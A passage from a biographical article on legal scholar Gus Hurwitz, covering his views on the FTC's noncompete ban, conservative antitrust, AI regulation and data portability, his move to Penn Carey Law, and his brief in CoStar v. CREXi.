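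In *The Legality of the FTC's Noncompete Ban Is Less Certain*, Hurwitz (2024) replied that Congress had deliberately left the question open. The 1975 amendment did not affect "any authority" the FTC had to make rules on methods of competition, without settling whether it had any. Representative Joel Broyhill told the House that he believed it had none. Senator Philip Hart assumed that it did, and expected Congress to review the results. The FTC then used its separate power over unfair or deceptive practices so aggressively that in 1980 Congress gave itself a veto over the agency's rules. The veto lapsed after three years, and the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional, but Hurwitz argued that the FTC had understood Congress's warning and stayed within its limits for 40 years.

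This history shows that members of Congress disagreed about the FTC's power, but it doesn't show that the FTC lacked it. The disagreement hurts the FTC mostly because of the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it makes a rule of great economic or political importance. Hurwitz also cited an informal survey in which only one of 17 law professors expected the ban to survive in court. Menand and Wu, in *On the FTC's Authority to Promulgate Trade Regulation Rules*, objected that the respondents were anonymous and gave no serious legal analysis, while 29 legal scholars had publicly signed a letter defending the rule. The professors surveyed were also predicting how judges would rule, and an accurate prediction would not show that the judges were right.

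The forecast proved right in August 2024, when a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, ruling that the FTC had no power to make it. The judge also found the evidence too weak for such a broad ban, although Hurwitz had expected the courts to defer to the agency on that point. In September 2025 the FTC, by then under the Republican Andrew Ferguson, stopped defending the rule. *The Trump FTC Was Right To Reverse the Non-Compete Ban* (RealClearMarkets, 2025) quoted Ferguson's view that the rule was "unlawful six ways from Sunday". Narendra, a former adviser to Khan, had argued in *Amid Bipartisan Calls to Ban Noncompete Agreements, a Moment of Truth* that abandoning the rule would contradict the Trump administration's promise to be pro-worker.

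After the Texas ruling, the FTC could still challenge noncompetes case by case. Hurwitz had been most anxious to protect that power, so the ruling hurt the agency less than he had feared.

### Conservative antitrust

The new Republican enforcers did not simply return to the old approach. FTC commissioner Mark Meador, in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative*, wrote that "concentrated economic power is just as dangerous as concentrated political power". In the October 2025 essay *The New Conservative Antitrust Is Not Here To Last*, Hurwitz criticized this "New Right" antitrust for many of the same reasons he had criticized Khan's. He did welcome the agencies' return to suing over past conduct instead of writing rules in advance.

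Meador wanted antitrust to serve populist ends. Hurwitz replied that ordinary people want conflicting things. Higher wages raise costs for small businesses and prices for shoppers, and a main street full of small shops is less convenient for customers and less secure for workers. He expected President Trump to decide whose interests came first, and Trump had grown friendlier to the technology companies the enforcers wanted to pursue. When the Justice Department won its search case against Google but did not get the structural remedy it wanted, Trump congratulated Google's chief executive.

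Hurwitz thought the courts would be the biggest obstacle. Read literally, the Sherman Act of 1890 would make every contract illegal, because every contract restrains somebody's trade. Judges have therefore read it narrowly. If enforcers insisted on the literal meaning, Hurwitz expected judges to strike the law down rather than apply it that way.

He conceded to Meador that Congress had repeatedly passed broad antitrust laws and that the courts had narrowed them, and he wrote that antitrust law should not work like this. So judges largely created the antitrust scalpel he defended in 2023, and his case against a broader reading is mostly a prediction about what they will accept. In the same series, Christopher Sagers was less sure that the new approach would fade. According to ProMarket's *Conservative Antitrust Something Possibly Kind of New Under the Sun Maybe* (2025), Sagers saw signs of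 real change among conservatives, not all of whom still accepted the Chicago School's free-market approach.

Hurwitz criticizes both parties, which suggests that his position on antitrust is not partisan. Funding remains a question because the essay discusses a case against Google in a year when Google listed ICLE among the groups it supported. Hurwitz reported no conflicts of interest, and the disclosure under the essay directs readers to ICLE's funding information.

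### Views on AI in 2023

Most of Hurwitz's known comments on AI regulation come from the May 2023 interview, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He called himself a supporter of AI and said people should not fear it. He thought Elon Musk and others in the industry were really arguing about the precautionary principle, the view that a risky activity should be restricted until it is shown to be safe enough.

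Lawyers were already debating whether a chatbot could commit defamation, whether generative AI violated copyright on a massive scale, and whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, covered a chatbot's answers. Hurwitz thought these debates, with the possible exception of the one on Section 230, put "the cart before the horse", because generative AI might be transformational and nobody yet understood it. He wanted society to work out first whether it was useful or dangerous and what guardrails it needed, and then ask how the law should enforce them. He made an exception for companies' lawyers, who needed to know what their clients could already be liable for.

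Courts cannot always wait for that discussion to finish. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime and that person sues, a judge has to decide the case under existing law. Such cases may also help society learn what guardrails it needs.

ICLE itself was more willing to rely on existing law. In June 2023 it answered a request for comment on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, Albrecht and colleagues, 2023) recommended letting the law on AI develop case by case, with new rules only for harms that existing laws miss. It compared AI to cameras, which the law does not license even though it punishes people who secretly film others. Hurwitz is not one of the six named authors, so the comment is not evidence of his own opinion, though it expresses a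 dislike of the precautionary principle that he shares.

Hurwitz also worried about bans. He wondered whether American politics was "flirting" with something like humanity's ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He said that it is frequently impossible to ban the bad uses of a technology and keep the good ones. ICLE's comment gave the example that a ban on facial recognition in public would also prevent the authorities from using it to find lost children. This is a good argument against banning a whole technology, but a much weaker one against banning a single use, such as identifying people at a protest.

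He also warned engineers that if they build something that frightens people, society will "lock it back up". He thought teachers should use the trolley problem, the puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, to make the same point. The designers of driverless cars do not really make choices like that, but the puzzle can teach them that society will judge their designs by its own values and may fine their company $100 million for a bad one.

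### "What's the denominator?"

Hurwitz told Hendrix that if he ever got a tattoo, it might be "what's the denominator?" He often wants to shout it at headlines that give the number of times something happened but not the total number of cases.

A headline that a medical chatbot gave 800 dangerous answers last year would not show how often it gave them. If the chatbot answered 4,000 questions, one answer in five was dangerous, and the company should probably withdraw it. If it answered 80 million, the rate was one in 100,000, and the next question is how often doctors or search engines make similar mistakes.

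The size of each harm matters too. Hurwitz said that policy should not change because of one terrible event that will never happen again, but that a moderately bad thing that happens 100,000 times a day and affects 90% of people deserves serious attention. With a new technology, it is hard to know that the terrible event will not happen again. A one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected toll as one certain death, and one can learn very little about such a risk by counting past incidents. In practice, usually only the company knows how many questions its chatbot has answered.

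He applied similar reasoning to children and social media. He said there was "plenty of evidence" that social media was not great for children and was changing how they develop in "really scary ways". He added that it also helped many children, especially those from disadvantaged and marginalized groups, and he wanted to know how large each effect was. He pointed out that almost every new technology had caused a scare about children. He disliked the idea of a ban, even one limited to children or to schools, and mentioned better education and more parental control as alternatives.

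### The case for earlier rules

Social media is also an awkward example for someone who wants society to reach a view before the law acts. By 2023, children had been using it for well over a decade, and school districts were suing the companies over harm they said had already happened.

The researcher Mark MacCarthy argued for earlier AI rules in June 2023 on Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, on which Hurwitz appeared at least 15 times from 2018 to 2023. According to the podcast's notes, MacCarthy dismissed warnings about human extinction as a science fiction distraction from copyright, privacy, fraud and competition problems that needed regulation now. The host, Stewart Baker, doubted that any of these required a new AI law. Copyright owners were already suing, the FTC was ready to act on fraud and monopolies, and Baker considered the privacy harms speculative.

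Hurwitz was on the same episode, but the notes do not record him taking part in that debate. They mention him in discussions of other subjects, including the FTC's attempt to stop Meta from making money from children's data, which he and Baker both thought too harsh a punishment. He returned in July for an episode on the voluntary commitments that AI companies had just made in Washington. ICLE's *Gus Hurwitz on AI Regulation* lists that episode's topics but not what he said about them.

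Others who answered the same government request as ICLE argued for early rules. In *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, Oduro, Singh and Metcalf (2023) wanted the law to require public documentation of AI systems, assessments of their impact and ways for people to seek redress. They argued that the public cannot protect itself from systems it has no right to inspect. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce* (2023) put the burden on the designers and users of AI to show that their products are safe and effective before and after release.

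The proposal for public documentation fits Hurwitz's thinking better than it might seem. If regulators should not act on a number without knowing its denominator, someone must require companies to publish the denominator. This rule would limit what companies can keep secret without banning anything, and it would give society some of the information Hurwitz wanted it to have before choosing guardrails.

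Hurwitz has since worked on AI standards at Penn Carey Law, but he made no public statement in 2025 or 2026 clearly confirming or revising the views he gave Hendrix in 2023. The October 2025 essay mentions AI only to explain why Trump, who wanted the United States to dominate the technology, was unlikely to support major antitrust cases against the companies building it.

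## Return to Penn Carey Law

In spring 2023 Hurwitz told Hendrix that he would leave Nebraska at the end of the semester for a new, still unannounced position. The position was at Penn Carey Law, where he had been CTIC's first research fellow about a decade earlier. He became a senior fellow at the school and CTIC's academic director. No source gives his starting date, but he had joined by the time of the school's 2024–25 faculty brochure.

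Hurwitz had been a full professor at Nebraska, a rank that normally comes with tenure at an American law school. A senior fellow normally has no tenure and works for a particular center or program. No source gives the terms of his appointment at Penn, but the brochure from Penn Carey Law suggests that he is not on the standing faculty, Penn's name for its tenured and tenure-track professors. It lists the standing faculty members with advanced degrees in economics, including one with only a master's. Hurwitz has a master's in economics but is not listed. The brochure does include a book he edited among recent faculty titles.

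Hurwitz was apparently still academic director in late 2026. The masthead of an early 2026 newsletter from CTIC (2026) names Christopher Yoo as founding director, Polk Wagner as co-director and Caroline Olson as managing director, but no academic director. The masthead probably doesn't list everyone, and the same newsletter reports Hurwitz's talks, press mentions and a court brief as faculty news. Biographies at ICLE and Lawfare still gave both of his Penn titles in mid-2026. On November 18, Legal Theory Blog's *Hurwitz on Data Portability* (2026) placed him at Penn without giving a title.

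### Why teach law to engineers

Hurwitz had started the Nebraska center partly to teach law students and legal scholars about technology, but by 2023 he was more interested in teaching engineers about law. He told Hendrix that he sometimes put a differential equation on a slide to express his view that giving engineers a little more knowledge of law and politics benefits society significantly more than giving lawyers a little more knowledge of technology.

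The inequality compares the value of one more hour of teaching in each field. A law school with ten technology courses may gain little from an eleventh, while an engineering school with no course on law could gain a lot from its first. If so, the advantage would shrink as engineers learned more law. Hurwitz offered no measurements, which would probably be hard to get.

Hurwitz argued that the basics of law are easy to teach. He called law "pretty simple" and thought its reputation for difficulty was partly a myth. Doing it well takes long practice, but an engineer can benefit from learning a few counterintuitive ideas without becoming a lawyer.

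One of these ideas is that law is not code. Engineers work with designed systems, and the legal system, with its constitution, statutes, regulations and contracts, looks like one of them. So they expect the statute book to contain specifications for a product that complies with the law. But legislatures change the law, and courts decide what its words mean, sometimes in ways that make little sense. Courts also strike down provisions that legislatures then never delete. Lawyers in the field know to ignore these provisions, but an engineer can't tell from the statute which ones they are.

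Hurwitz also complained about the "absolute uselessness" of the trolley problem as teachers usually present it to engineers, with a driverless car that must hit either one person or five. He accepted that it is a good introduction to ethics, because a small change in the story can make someone's first answer look monstrous. But he did not expect it to make engineers more ethical designers, only to show them that society, not engineers, settles such questions.

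He may have given engineers too small a part in this. Suppose a team has to decide how sure a car must be that a shape is a pedestrian before it brakes hard. With a 30% threshold, the car will hit fewer people but make more needless stops and be rear-ended more often. A 90% threshold has the opposite effect. The team's choice divides the danger between pedestrians and passengers, even though nobody on the team is choosing between one death and five, and the car may be on the road for years before a court looks at it. This is a good reason to teach engineers some ethics as well as law.

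### Programs at Penn and the Seoul conference

According to his Silicon Flatirons biography, Hurwitz's main task at Penn is to develop academic and research programs between the engineering and law schools. He told Hendrix in 2023 that he was thinking about new courses, but none of his biographies lists a course he has taught at Penn.

Hurwitz is most clearly linked to Penn's program in public interest technology, which trains people to use technology for the public good. The SNF Paideia Program lists him under PIT-UN, a network of universities in this field. In *AI and the DMZ*, Robbins described meeting Hurwitz in fall 2025 while speaking by video to graduate students in Penn's program about how they used AI. CTIC also holds a Law and Computer Science Roundtable, but the May 2026 meeting was the twelfth, so it probably began well before he returned. Yoo also has a secondary appointment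 in computer science. Penn's law and engineering schools were already connected, and it is hard to tell how much Hurwitz has added.

He has done some of his AI work with Seoul National University. The Federalist Society's biography mentions an AI standardization initiative there but doesn't identify the standards or any results. Standardization usually means agreeing on common technical specifications or procedures, such as how to test a system and report the results. Engineers expect law to be much more like a standard of this kind than like a statute.

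The university's AI Policy Initiative has run conferences since 2017, according to the SNU Center for Trustworthy AI's *Seoul AI Policy Conference 2025* (2025). CTIC co-sponsored the June 16–17, 2026 conference, and Yoo co-hosted it. Hurwitz organized the opening panel, "AI in the Ivory Tower: Human Agency in Education and Research," and invited Robbins to speak on it. Speakers on other panels included Charlotte Tschider, a co-author of Hurwitz's cybersecurity textbook, and Woodrow Hartzog, who had defended the FTC settlements he criticized.

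Robbins reported that Hurwitz shared an unfinished piece on AI in education with the panel. It concerns tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and can pass on only through relationships. A senior engineer may sense that a design will fail before being able to explain why, and a junior colleague develops the same sense by working alongside them. If AI gives every student textbook knowledge cheaply, the remaining advantage will belong to students with good mentors, which is presumably why Hurwitz connected the subject to equity. He also thought that universities had become too much alike and that AI might bring attention back to the individual.

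This fits his earlier remark that thinking like a lawyer takes practice. It also raises a question about his plans for engineers, because the simple ideas he wants to teach them are the part of law a chatbot can explain most easily.

### Research since 2023

The Federalist Society's biography also mentions a UNICEF study of broadband for public schools in Rwanda, but it doesn't describe his role or the study's findings. The subject was familiar, since rural internet access had been an early priority of the Nebraska center. The book in the Penn brochure is *Media and Society After Technological Disruption*, a 2024 collection he edited. Most of its contributors are law professors.

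He is also working on a book about conglomerate and ecosystem theories of antitrust. Antitrust cases usually concern companies that compete with each other or buy from each other. Conglomerate theories concern a company that operates in several separate markets and might use its strength in one to win another. Ecosystem theories apply this idea to products that work together. For example, a phone, a watch and a payment service from one company may each be easy to replace, but a customer who uses all three will find it harder to leave.

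*The Unbearable Lightness of Data Portability*, accepted by the *Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts*, also concerns the difficulty of leaving a digital service. Data portability is the ability to get one's personal data from one service and move it to another. European privacy law requires it, as do the EU's Digital Markets Act and California's privacy statutes. According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, Hurwitz argues that these laws combined three older ideas without establishing which should control. The first, from Europe, is that people have a right to control information about themselves. The second comes from industry-specific rules, such as the right to keep a phone number when changing carriers. The third, which he considers the least examined, is the ideal of open systems, once summed up in the slogan "information wants to be free."

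The choice matters because the ideas call for different rules. A person who wants to know what a company has on file needs all of it, in readable form. Someone switching banks needs only the records that the new bank's computers can use. If a social network lets users export everything, the file may include messages and photos from friends who never agreed to the move.

Hurwitz describes the article as the first comprehensive account of the evidence on how portability has worked. It covers audits of what companies send back when people ask for their data, studies of whether new competitors appear and who benefits, and formal models of when portability makes people better or worse off. He finds that portability has weak or distorted effects on competition. New companies tend to enter at the edges of a market instead of challenging incumbents, and regulators have to keep managing the details.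 He also finds cream-skimming, in which new companies take only the most profitable customers.

Suppose a bank has 50 careful borrowers, with expected losses of $20 each, and 50 risky ones, with expected losses of $100 each. It charges everyone $60 to cover those losses. A new lender can now see the careful borrowers' records and offers them loans for $30. They leave, and the bank has to charge the rest $100. The careful borrowers save $30 each, and the risky ones pay $40 more. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the careful borrowers should have been subsidizing the risky ones.

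He concludes that portability rules are easiest to defend when the data is standardized, a service needs it to operate, and it is closely tied to making services work together. Phone numbers meet this test, because a customer who changes carriers can still get calls from everyone. An archive of old posts does not, because the friends who read them are still on the old network. This argument is persuasive about competition but weaker against a privacy law, because people may have good reason to want a copy of their data even if no new company uses it.

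### Consumers who learn

On March 17, 2026, Hurwitz presented "Consumers are a They" at a George Mason law and economics workshop. A later version is apparently *The Consumer Protection Paradox*, written with Gregory Dickinson of Stanford and forthcoming in the *Emory Law Journal*. In the abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Paper*, Hurwitz and Dickinson object that consumer protection law treats "the consumer" as a single, unchanging person. They argue that regulators look at the moment when someone makes a bad choice, but buyers differ in sophistication and can gain it through experience.

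The paradox is presumably that protecting consumers can take away the experience that teaches them to be careful. For example, a music service might offer a free month and then charge $12 without a reminder. A customer who is charged this way once will probably check the terms of later free offers, including kinds that no regulator has thought about. If the law required a reminder, the customer would save $12 but might never learn to check.

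This works best for small mistakes that people have many chances to repeat. Most people buy a house only a few times, and a bad mortgage can cost them tens of thousands of dollars before they learn anything. Sellers learn too, and can replace a trick that customers have begun to notice. Losing $12 to learn a lesson is also harder on someone with little money.

### CoStar v. CREXi

In January 2026 Hurwitz signed a Supreme Court brief supporting CoStar, which sells information about commercial real estate. CoStar had sued a younger competitor, Commercial Real Estate Exchange (CREXi), in 2020, accusing it of copying tens of thousands of images and using other companies' passwords to get into CoStar's database. CREXi filed antitrust counterclaims. A district court dismissed them, holding that CREXi had not shown monopoly power and that CoStar's agreements were not exclusive, according to the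 Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *CoStar Group Inc v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange Inc*. The Ninth Circuit revived the counterclaims in June 2025.

The brief was about exclusive dealing, in which a company gets its customers to agree not to deal with its competitors. CoStar's contracts with property brokers did not expressly require this, but CREXi alleged that they had the same effect because their terms were so broad that brokers were afraid to work with anyone else. For instance, a broker might hesitate to advertise a building on CREXi without knowing which photos CoStar's contract covered. CoStar asked the Court whether the Sherman Act allows such a claim when there are no exclusive terms, programs or policies. SCOTUSblog's *CoStar Group, Inc. v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange, Inc* shows that CoStar also raised a second question, about refusing to deal with a competitor,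 which the brief did not argue.

In *Brief of Former Antitrust Officials and Antitrust Scholars to US Supreme Court*, Muris, Abbott and colleagues urged the justices to take the case and reject CREXi's theory. Timothy Muris is a former FTC chairman. Three of the five signers, including Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, work at ICLE, though all signed in a personal capacity. They argued that courts had taken the test of a contract's "practical effect" from cases under a different law, the Clayton Act, without explaining why it belonged in the Sherman Act. Earlier courts that accepted the theory also had more evidence. In one case, a maker of pipe fittings told distributors that they would lose their rebates and get no supplies for 12 weeks if they bought elsewhere, whereas here the Ninth Circuit relied on what brokers feared.

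The signers wanted a rule clear enough for companies to follow by reading their own contracts, because a company cannot easily know how nervous those contracts make other people. But a monopolist could write vague terms in order to make people nervous, and a rule based on the text would protect it. A text-based rule is also in some tension with what Hurwitz tells engineers, who he thinks put too much faith in the written text of laws and contracts.

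The case was also at an early stage. Writing for CREXi in *Brief in Opposition*, Spiro, Thompson and Sullivan (2026) stressed that the Ninth Circuit had to accept the company's allegations as true. CREXi had at first declined to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's *CoStar Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Commercial Real Estate Exchange, Inc* (2025) records that the Court requested a response, which a single justice can prompt, on January 14, a week after Hurwitz and the others filed their brief.

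On March 23 the Court declined to hear the case, as Bloomberg Law's *CoStar Must Face CREXi’s Revived Monopoly Claim as Justices Pass* (2026) reported. The refusal lets CREXi pursue its counterclaims and leaves in place the disagreement among appeals courts that the signers had asked the Court to resolve. It does not mean that the justices agreed with the Ninth Circuit.
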